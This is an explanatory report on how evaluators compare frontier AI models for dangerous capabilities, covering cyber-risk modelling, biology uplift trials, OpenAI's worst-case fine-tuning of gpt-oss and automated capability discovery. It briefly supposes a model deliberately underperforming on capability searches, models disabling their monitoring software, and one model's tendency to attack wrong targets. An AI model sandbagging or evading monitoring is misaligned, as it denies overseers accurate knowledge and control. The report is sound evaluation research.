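| Second stage, from 0.05 to 0.4 | 4% |
| Both stages | 7.2% |

The gain on the second stage multiplies the chance of a successful attack by eight, while the gain on the first less than doubles it, even though the first gain would look slightly larger on a benchmark that tested both skills (40 percentage points against 35). If attackers already pass a stage with probability p, improving that stage can multiply the overall chance by at most 1/p. Even a perfect model could therefore only double the chance of a successful attack by improving the first stage, but could increase it twentyfold by improving the second.

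Removing a bottleneck also makes other skills more important. The better first stage adds 0.4 percentage points with the bottleneck and 3.2 points without it. Evaluators may be right to dismiss an ability in one model but still need to reconsider it when a later model or tool removes the bottleneck.

Attackers can also get past a bottleneck by trying repeatedly. If failures don't expose them, ten independent tries at the second stage give them a 40% chance of at least one success, the same as with the better model in the table.

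Evaluators can find bottlenecks by looking at which steps take the most resources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a 2025 study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents in which cyberattackers used AI. The researchers chose representative attacks, asked experts which steps took at least 10% of an attacker's total resources, and measured how much AI reduced the resources needed for those steps.

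In biology, developers often use expert performance as the standard. If novices with a model still do much worse than experts on a key task, the developer can conclude that the bottleneck remains. This assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when novices approach expert level. Experts may also have chosen the wrong bottleneck to test. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that can't come up with new biological threats but could still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

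### Putting numbers on a threat model

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated how much AI adds to the damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. The project was led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. For each kind of attack, the researchers used a formula like the one from Anterola and colleagues, but counted the attackers separately from the attempts each one makes:

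expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They calculated the chance of success stage by stage, as in the example above. The stages came from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers.

Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, and each success does $200,000 of damage. If 0.5% of attempts succeed, the ten successes do $2 million of damage a year. If a new model raises the success rate to 4%, the annual damage rises to $16 million. If the model also leads another 100 groups to make as many attempts each, the damage rises to $32 million.

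The baseline in the SaferAI study is a world in which AI gives attackers little or no help. The researchers based it on records from security companies, governments and the police, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. A specialist then reviewed each set of figures.

The harder part was linking benchmark scores to the formula. The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked cybersecurity experts to suppose that attackers had a model that could solve a given task and all the easier ones. The experts then estimated, for example, how many attackers there would be and how often they would get through a given stage. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range.

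A single scenario had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 sets of estimates, discuss them with the group and then make them again. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. A computer then drew many random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to produce a spread of possible totals.

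The results suggest that the best models of autumn 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. The researchers also calculated how much each part of the formula contributed. Because the parts multiply, each one's share is the logarithm of the factor by which it grew, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the harm grew. For example, if a model raises the number of attackers by half, doubles their attempts and triples their success rate, the harm grows ninefold, and the shares are 18%, 32% and 50%. No single part dominated across the nine scenarios, so an evaluator who measures only whether attacks succeed could miss much of the added harm.

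The figures are very uncertain. AI seemed to reduce the harm in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which left out some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average.

In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the two groups' figures for the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave an estimate three times lower than the baseline, apparently by mistake, and another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.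 Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

### Are these estimates just guesswork?

Critics can fairly call the link between benchmarks and harm guesswork. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success. The problem is worse for rare catastrophes. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates of such events depend on debatable assumptions and may give a range too broad to show where to set a limit.

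Supporters reply that deciding to release a model already involves a judgement about risk, and that it is better to make that judgement explicit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* argues that it is hard to disprove a claim that AI will "significantly" increase damage, whereas people can check a forecast of a tenfold increase against later losses. Explicit estimates also show where experts disagree. Two people with opposite views of a model's risk may find they agree about three stages of an attack and disagree only about the fourth, and an experiment might settle that disagreement.

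The paper's comparison with aviation shows how useful such estimates can be. US rules require that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flight hours. But aviation, like the railways, has a long record of accidents to draw on.

For now, rough estimates are most useful for deciding what to test. In the four-stage example, an evaluator can see that the second stage deserves the most attention without knowing whether its success rate is 3% or 8%. But a release decision that depends on whether the expected harm is $2 million or $16 million needs better evidence.

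### Measuring uplift in people

Evaluators can replace some of these guesses with measurements by running an uplift trial, which tests how much better people do a task with AI than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple measure:

uplift = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If nobody can do the task without AI but some people can with it, the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. They also recommend testing the AI alone, because participants may only be passing on its answers. Evaluators should report the success rates alongside the ratio, since a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% are both fivefold uplifts.

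The largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory is the 153-person trial mentioned earlier, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 76 people with little or no laboratory experience to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

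The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 smaller steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

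Assembling DNA was much harder for the AI group, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn hands-on techniques better from a demonstration than from text.

AI had a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI beat those without it on seven of eight biology benchmarks. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Some of the same models were available in both studies, so the difference in results probably comes more from the kind of work than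 from the models. If laboratory skill is the main obstacle, a large gain on written tasks may not make an attack much more likely.

### What a null result shows

The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had much less power, meaning a much lower chance of detecting a real effect:

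| If AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to | Chance that the trial would have detected it |
|---|---|
| about 12% | 36% |
| about 17% | 73% |

If you thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to have no effect or to raise the success rate to 12%, a non-significant result should lower your confidence in the effect only from 50% to about 40%. You would expect such a result about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, but also 64% of the time if it raised the rate to 12%.

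The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. If the true success rate with AI had been 40%, it would have been extremely unlikely for only four of 77 people to succeed. But this evidence applies only to the models tested, to novices with four hours of AI training and to an eight-week limit. Later models may help more, and people may get better at using them.

The trial could also have been easier than a real attack, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. A real attacker would have to find the space, equipment and materials. The trial could therefore overstate what novices can achieve, and it could also understate what AI can add.

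A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance when safety is at stake, which would require about 550 people in each group. They also ask researchers to run an equivalence test before claiming that a model has no important effect.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

Both of these 2026 biology studies compared AI with no AI, so neither measured what a new model adds beyond an older one. A trial to measure that needs one group with the internet alone, one with the older model and one with the new model.

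One earlier trial comes closer. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists an uplift of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. If both figures use the same control group, people with Opus did about 1.5 times as well as people with Sonnet. But Anthropic released the two models together, so this compares a stronger model with a weaker one of the same generation. The paper also lists only a descriptive analysis, so the gap could be partly due to chance.

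Such comparisons may be rare because a three-group trial needs so many participants. Suppose 7% of people succeed with the internet alone, 10% with last year's model and 13% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the two models, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group, 18 times as many as in the laboratory trial.

Researchers can get more information from each participant by scoring how far people progress as well as whether they finish. Hong and colleagues did this and found signs of a benefit that the completion rates didn't show. The Frontier Model Forum suggests running large trials periodically, rather than for every release, and applying the results to similar models.

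Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

predicted uplift = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

B₁ to Bₙ are a model's benchmark scores, and the weights β₁ to βₙ come from earlier trials. Developers would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction exceeded a limit set in advance. This could work well for small updates, but it is less reliable for a model with a new kind of ability, because the weights come from trials of models that didn't have it.

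### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible and compared the result with existing models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether an attacker could train the model to reach the company's "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

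To test the model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They first rewarded the model for answering harmful requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve hacking challenges.

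On one set of questions about biological threats, the model OpenAI released scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored higher than human experts. But it did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had created training data for that skill. If finding mistakes is the bottleneck, the improvement on the other questions matters less.

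OpenAI compared the trained model with a version of its o3 model that didn't refuse requests. It had judged o3 to be below the High threshold. On OpenAI's biology tests, the trained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, but often only slightly. In tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity.

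OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the High threshold and that releasing it would add little to the biological capabilities already available in open models. The conclusion about added capabilities is fairly strong. The researchers didn't give the rival open models the same harmful training or tools, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. The conclusion about the High threshold depends more on OpenAI's own judgement, because another team might have found a better way to train the model. The comparison with other open models also measures only marginal risk, which is the risk gpt-oss adds to what those models already pose.

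### What ability leaves out

Two models with the same abilities can create very different risks, depending on who can use them and what stands in the way. In the earlier example, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, and a new model raises the success rate from 0.5% to 4%. The number of successful attacks depends on several things that a test of the model doesn't measure:

| Situation | Successful attacks per year |
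|---|---|
| No group has the new model | 10 |
| All 100 groups have it | 80 |
| Safeguards keep it from 80 of the groups | 24 |
| All 100 groups have it, but defenders halve the success rate of the third stage | 40 |
| All 100 groups have it, and 100 more groups start attacking | 160 |

Murray and colleagues assume in their models that attackers can use all of an AI system's abilities. They say they could add the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but left it out because determined attackers can still do so on even the best systems.

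The price of using a model affects how many people try to misuse it. An attack with a 4% chance of earning $200,000 loses money on average if each attempt costs $10,000, but is very profitable at $1,000. Developers should therefore review their threat models when they make a model much cheaper or raise its usage limits.

Propensity matters most when the danger comes from the model itself. Suppose two models can each disable their monitoring software in half their attempts. The old one tries once in 10 million tasks and the new one once in a million. If each does 20 million tasks a day, the old model succeeds about once a day and the new one about ten times. A capability test would show no difference. The number of tasks matters just as much, because doing ten times as many tasks also produces ten times as many successes.

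Defences can reduce the added risk, but they take time. Murray and colleagues left new defences out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. The delay varies with the danger. A company can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes months or longer. The same increase in an attacker's abilities could therefore lead to more lasting damage in biology than in cybersecurity.

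This risk calculation also has trouble with attacks that have never happened. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateur hackers who target the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are both zero, so multiplying them by any uplift still gives zero. Evaluators would have to estimate from scratch how many people might try. They can at least describe the stages of that attack, which they can't do for a danger no one has thought of.

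## How can evaluators find risks that nobody listed in advance?

A threat model starts from a danger that someone has already named, and benchmarks similarly reveal only the abilities that their designers thought to test. Suppose a new model can tell from style alone which of twenty people wrote an anonymous letter. That could expose whistleblowers, but evaluators could run every science, coding and hacking test mentioned so far without noticing the ability.

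*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) is an early account of this problem. Average performance improves predictably as models grow, but a particular ability can stay unknown until someone happens to enter a prompt that brings it out. One of the paper's examples is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had given GPT-3 extra training in role-play. Players found that the right inputs would get the model to discuss any topic, so although it seemed to have one use, it still had the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

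Ganguli and colleagues also had language models predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They chose this task to show how a harmful ability can develop unnoticed in a field where people don't normally use language models. They don't think anyone should use the models to predict reoffending.

### What existing tests and policies leave out

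Widely used benchmarks barely test some of the dangers already on official lists. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) took 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the EU's Code of Practice and used an AI model to judge which ones each of 194,955 benchmark questions tested.

| Capability or propensity | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Making things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
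| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying, improving or modifying itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |
| Conflict or poor coordination with other AI systems | 0 |

The small counts are approximate, because the AI judge missed about a quarter of the capabilities that human experts had marked in a sample. The questions also came from only six benchmarks, mostly of general knowledge and reasoning. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and the six include none of the specialist tests of hacking or laboratory skills that developers run. So the study shows that a high score on popular benchmarks is weak evidence about these dangers, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for them.

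Company policies do little to help evaluators find unlisted risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave nine of twelve companies 0% for their commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three no more than 10%. Amazon and G42 indicated that attack exercises might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of them described a process for finding new categories. An early version of OpenAI's framework provided for a team to identify and add new categories. The review covers written promises, so a company may do more than it has committed to. The review also predates Anthropic's policy of February 2026.

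### Experts without a script

The simplest way to look for unlisted risks is to give specialists the model and let them explore. A locksmith, a tax lawyer and a nurse will each try things that a software engineer wouldn't think of, and each can recognise an answer that is unusually good for their field. They should have a version without safeguards and the tools that users will get. They follow up anything that looks odd instead of moving on to the next question.

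Before each attempt, the specialist should write down whether they expect the model to succeed. Otherwise they can easily decide afterwards that a result was surprising, or that it was obvious all along. They should also record attempts that produced no discoveries, so that readers can tell whether three discoveries came from 30 attempts or 3,000.

Researchers have published methods for this kind of probing since at least 2022, but companies have generally not made them part of their safety policies. Expert time is expensive. A group's findings also depend on who is in it, so a panel without a linguist might never try the anonymous letters.

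### Using one model to explore another

A program can try far more tasks than a panel can. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, have one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The same model can play both roles. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The scientist reads a random sample of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
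2. It writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions, several examples and a scoring rule. It checks how easily the subject solves them and adjusts the difficulty.
3. The software finds the most similar tasks in the archive. If the new family isn't "interestingly new" by comparison, the scientist discards it.
4. The subject attempts the tasks several times. The software records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

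With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families at about 10 cents per task. The families covered many areas, including puzzles, programming and legal texts. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores mostly agreed with human scores, with an F1 of 0.86 (a score of 1 would mean the scorer caught every real success and reported no false ones). The automatic scorer was slightly too generous, and it agreed with people less often on very difficult tasks. This is a serious weakness in a search for new capabilities, because a task that no earlier model could do will usually be difficult.

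One of the successes that Lu and colleagues highlight looks like a mistake. GPT-4o had to describe a solid object, given its front, side and top views. The front view, a square with a triangle on top, is 7 units tall, while the side view is 5, so no object fits both. GPT-4o answered that the object was a pyramid, which would have no square section in its front view. A person should therefore check any finding before it affects a decision.

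The choice of scientist also affects which tasks the search finds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, with GPT-4o still the subject, the search produced 2,873 new task families instead of 1,330. Many were more unusual, such as designing a language for a species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several models as scientists.

That may not be enough for a model that outperforms all others, because older models may be unable to invent or grade tasks that only the new one can do. The new model could serve as both scientist and subject, but it might overlook the same things in both roles. It could also deliberately underperform as the subject or avoid certain tasks as the scientist.

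To compare two models, evaluators should run the search on the new model and then give the tasks it solved to the old one. If they only reuse tasks from a search on the old model, they may miss capabilities that only the new model has. Lu and colleagues similarly gave GPT-4o's 1,330 task families to a weaker model, Llama 3 8B. It did much worse than GPT-4o on multi-step reasoning, but the gap was smaller in imaginative writing.

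All these tasks were in text and needed only one reply. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about finding dangers that appear when a model works for hours with tools, as in the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Comparing how two models behave

Evaluators can also give two models the same prompts and have a program look for patterns in how their answers differ. *VibeCheck* (2024) had a language model propose differences from small batches of answers, then tested whether those differences could identify which model had written an answer to a new prompt. It also compared the differences with ones that human annotators had found.

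*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) criticises such methods for lacking rigorous statistical checks. Its software first groups prompts by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers from the two models being compared and proposes one difference between them. A second language model then scores how well each answer to a new set of prompts fits that description, without knowing which model wrote it. The software keeps a difference only if the scores distinguish the two models being compared, after a correction for the number of differences tested.

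To test the method, the researchers took two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and told one to adopt a persona. They did this four times with each of 36 personas. In all 144 runs, the method found at least one difference that matched the persona, even though the prompts were about other traits. On average, it found the persona in 65% of the prompt groups. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers chose personas with concrete effects on behaviour.

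With real changes to models, the results depended heavily on the prompts. Knowledge editing is meant to alter a model within a narrow area. After this change, about 30% of the proposed differences passed the test with prompts about personality and values, and about 75% passed with prompts designed to bring out stereotypes. A model trained by distillation to reason step by step showed the opposite pattern, with 80% passing on the first set and 51% on the second. An evaluator who used only one set could misjudge which model had changed more.

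Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for differences with 1,000 prompts from real conversations and checked them on 500 others. They measure each proposed difference in two ways:

frequency = answers where the difference appears ÷ all answers compared

accuracy = cases where it points to the right model ÷ cases where it appears

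It helps to keep how often a difference appears separate from how reliably it identifies the right model. Suppose one difference appears in 10% of comparisons and always identifies the right model, while another appears in every comparison and is right 55% of the time. If an evaluator subtracts the wrong cases from the right ones, both score 10%, even though the first could be a rare and dangerous behaviour and the second might be a slight preference for longer words.

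In one experiment, the researchers compared a model with a copy that had extra training on risky financial advice, and the method found that the copy gave harmful advice. This difference had an accuracy of 100% but appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons, so an evaluator who ranked differences by frequency could easily have missed it.

The method also found changes that Google hadn't documented between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The newer version used tables in 13.9% of its answers, up from 0.7%, and wrote more equations. Neither change would be a reason to delay a release.

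A harder test was a model whose extra training had led it to assume that the user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues tried two methods that compare models' outputs, and both missed the assumption because the model never stated it in its answers. Few of the prompts called for any mention of the user's gender.

### How many of the discoveries are false?

When a program proposes hundreds of differences, some will appear real by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens using the false discovery rate, which is the average share of reported findings that are wrong.

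The researchers tried several ways of having one AI model investigate another. The simplest was to ask the model about its own behaviour. In the most elaborate, the investigating model chose each question based on earlier answers and kept a research log. The researchers tried these methods on harmless questions, such as under what conditions a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and tested each finding on 100 new prompts. The false discovery rates ranged from 0.4 to nearly 1. None of the methods included a statistical test, so the investigating model had to decide what counted as a pattern.

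To reduce the errors, Madras and colleagues used half of the prompts to search and the other half to test the findings. They measured the evidence for each finding with an e-value, which works like the winnings from a series of bets. The investigator starts with $1 and bets against the claim that there is no pattern. If there really is none, the investigator can't expect to make money. A p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there is no pattern, can be converted into an e-value:

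E = κ × p^(κ − 1)

The researchers must choose κ, a number between 0 and 1, in advance. With κ at 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives an e-value of 5. They multiply the e-values from new batches of prompts, so four batches with e-values of 5 give 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625.

The software then ranks the findings by e-value and accepts the top k, where k is the largest number for which:

k × (e-value of the finding ranked k) ≥ number of findings allowed for ÷ target false discovery rate

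With 20 findings and a target of 10%, a single finding would need an e-value of at least 200 to pass on its own, but five could pass together if each had at least 40.

This brought the false discovery rate down to about the target, but also reduced true discoveries by 36% on average with the same number of prompts. One reason is that evaluators must decide in advance how many findings to allow for. If they allow for 100 and test only 40, the standard is 2.5 times stricter than it needs to be. The researchers' own method, DISCO, adjusts to the number actually tested and yielded more true discoveries than comparable methods.

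Like the Holm correction, this rule is too strict for the first stage of a safety search. Evaluators can retest the potentially dangerous findings on new prompts and save the rule for a published list that others will rely on.

False alarms are less of a problem when testing for capabilities than when testing for propensities. If a model breaks into a secure practice server once, and a person confirms that it didn't cheat, evaluators know that it can. To show that it breaks into servers more often than its predecessor, they need to run many trials of both models.

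### What makes a finding interesting?

Even a true finding may not be worth anyone's time, and there is no objective way to decide whether it is. Lu and colleagues leave the decision to the scientist model. Kempf and colleagues have three language models rate each difference from 1 to 5, guided by examples, and average the ratings. They acknowledge that even people might disagree about what is interesting.

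The findings that a language model rates as interesting may also have little to do with danger. It might rate an invented language above a drop in small mistakes on customs forms, even though the second could matter to a smuggler. Evaluators should therefore have specialists in several kinds of harm review the findings, along with a random sample of those the software discarded.

### Ability scales

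Evaluators can look for surprises more systematically if they first predict what a model should be able to do. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues proposed general scales that rate how much a task demands of each ability, such as reasoning or knowledge. Evaluators can then use a model's results on many rated tasks to build a profile of its abilities. The model's level on each scale can be defined as the demand at which it succeeds half the time.

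For example, suppose a model's level in reasoning is 3.2 and a new task requires 4.5. With a slope of 2, the usual S-shaped formula gives a chance of success of σ(2 × (3.2 − 4.5)), or about 7%. If the model solves eight of ten such tasks, it may have seen the answers in training, the rating may be wrong, or the model may have an ability that the profile doesn't capture.

These scales can help evaluators choose which results to investigate, and they let evaluators compare models that were given different tests. But the scales are themselves a list that somebody wrote. If the ability to recognise an author's style isn't on that list, and none of the rated tasks involve authorship, the profile won't show that ability.

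### Looking inside the models

Evaluators with access to a model's parameters can also compare its internal activity with that of an older model. This might reveal a difference that doesn't appear in either model's answers. Kempf and colleagues think such a comparison could plausibly have exposed the hidden assumption about the user's gender.

They did try a related technique that doesn't need such access. They gave both models' answers to a third model, the "reader", and used a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the reader's internal activity into features, many of which people can interpret. They then looked for features that appeared more often with one model's answers than with the other's. The results were about as accurate as those of the simpler method, but more literal. For example, the simpler method found that Gemini organised information in tables, while this one found that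 it used more pipe and hyphen characters. The technique also missed the gender assumption, because it examined the reader's activity and not the tested models' activity.

Comparing the internals of an old and a new model is most practical for developers, who have the parameters of their own models. Outsiders can do it with open-weight models. An unfamiliar internal feature only suggests where to look, so evaluators still have to show that the model can do something with it.

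### When has a search gone on long enough?

A search that finds nothing still gives some information. If a behaviour appears in a share p of independent probes (attempts to bring something out), the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule:

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 probes without a finding, the true rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%. That may be a lot for a widely used model:

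| Probes without a finding | Upper limit on the rate | Possible cases in 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

The rule assumes that evaluators recognise the behaviour whenever it appears. If they notice it only half the time, the limits double.

The same rule can help reviewers check what a filter discarded. In the main experiment by Lu and colleagues, 3,670 of the 5,000 rounds added nothing to the archive. If reviewers looked at a random 200 of those and found nothing important, the upper limit on the share of important tasks would be 1.5%, so the other 3,470 could still contain about 50.

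When a search does find things, evaluators can estimate how much is left from the findings that appeared only once:

chance that the next probe shows something new ≈ findings seen exactly once ÷ number of probes

If 12 findings each appeared once in 1,000 probes, the estimated chance that another probe will find something new is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This works because a probe picked at random from the 1,000 adds something new to the other 999 only if it was the sole source of a finding, which is true of 12 of them. The estimate doesn't measure how many findings remain or how dangerous they are.

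This formula works only for independent probes, so it doesn't suit a search that deliberately avoids repeating itself. Lu and colleagues could instead count how many proposals passed their filter. About 20% still passed at the end of the 5,000 rounds, which suggests that the search was far from complete.

Two independent teams can also estimate the total number of surprises from the overlap between their findings. If one team finds 20, the other finds 15 and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60. Together they have found 30, so about 30 remain. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the same easy ones.

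These estimates apply only to the kind of probe used. For example, an evaluator who saw no sign of the hidden gender assumption in 1,000 ordinary conversations could conclude that it rarely appears in such conversations. But the assumption was still there, and a user who asked what to wear to a wedding might have brought it out. So 500 prompts of a different kind may be more useful than another 10,000 of the same kind.

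### From a surprise to a test

Suppose a linguist on an expert panel notices that a new model has correctly named the author of an anonymous letter. The evaluators first try to repeat the result with 100 new letters, giving the model 20 possible authors for each and samples of those authors' writing. The letters should be unpublished, because a published letter and its author's name might be in the model's training data. Guessing would get about five right, and the model gets 62.

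The evaluators should next run the baseline models. Last year's model gets nine right with the linguist's prompt, but the linguist developed that prompt on the new model. With a prompt that suits it better, the old model gets 31, which reduces the new model's lead from 53 points to 31. The evaluators should also try existing software for identifying authors. If the software gets 60 right, people could already identify authors about as well without the new model, although the model may make it cheaper or easier.

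The evaluators then need a threat model. An employer who wants to unmask a whistleblower may have only 20 suspects and years of their emails, so comparing writing styles could be the main obstacle. Someone who wants to identify a blogger among millions of people would first have to narrow the list, and a test with 20 candidates provides little evidence of whether a model can do that. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards et al., 2025) points out that general lists of risks and benchmarks don't show which risks matter for a particular use. In its example, the same error rate in summaries may be harmless for film reviews and serious for legal contracts.

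If the threat is credible, the evaluators write a test that others can repeat. It might use 20, 200 and 2,000 candidates per letter, with fixed instructions and a scoring rule. They should keep some letters private and replace them over time. Before testing the next model, they should decide what score would require safeguards. The risk is then on the list, and evaluators can compare each new model with earlier ones.

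Someone at the company must also have the job of adding the risk to its safety policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave ten of the twelve companies 10% or less on this point because their policies set out no clear process for changing how they manage risk when they discover a new one.

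## How well have comparisons of real models worked?

A past comparison did well if independent testers later got a similar result, and badly if the model soon did something dangerous that the comparison should have revealed. Outsiders can't judge some comparisons either way, because only the developer has the evidence. These are the main cases from late 2024 to December 2026:

| New model | Compared with | Verdict | How it held up |
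|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Four OpenAI and Anthropic models | About level, apart from cryptography | Reasonable, but it applied to a faulty version |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Leading American models | About eight months behind | Success: it corrected the developer's own account |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Earlier models, mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | A jump in cyberattack ability | Success, though forecasts had been too low |
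| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's Critical threshold | A step up in cybersecurity, but below Critical | Missed a tendency to attack the wrong targets |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol and the Critical threshold | Critical in cybersecurity | Developer's evidence at first, then support from a government test |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Claude Mythos 5 | Better, but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview | Nobody outside can check |
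| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | First released model rated High for AI self-improvement | Outside testers disagreed about its other gains |

### Government tests with reference models

In December 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with four reference models: o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* includes these results:

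| Test | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 57% | 58% |

The institutes judged o1 largely on par with the reference models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that none of the others could. The two institutes' hacking challenges gave opposite results, so o1 might have looked like an advance in cybersecurity if only the American institute had tested it, or a step back if only the British one had.

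Even the American result was weak evidence of an advance. Of the 40 challenges, o1 solved 18 (45%) and the best reference model solved 14 (35%). Since o1 solved everything that any reference model solved, the two differed on only four challenges, all of which o1 solved. If two equally good models differed on four challenges, one of them would solve all four one time in eight.

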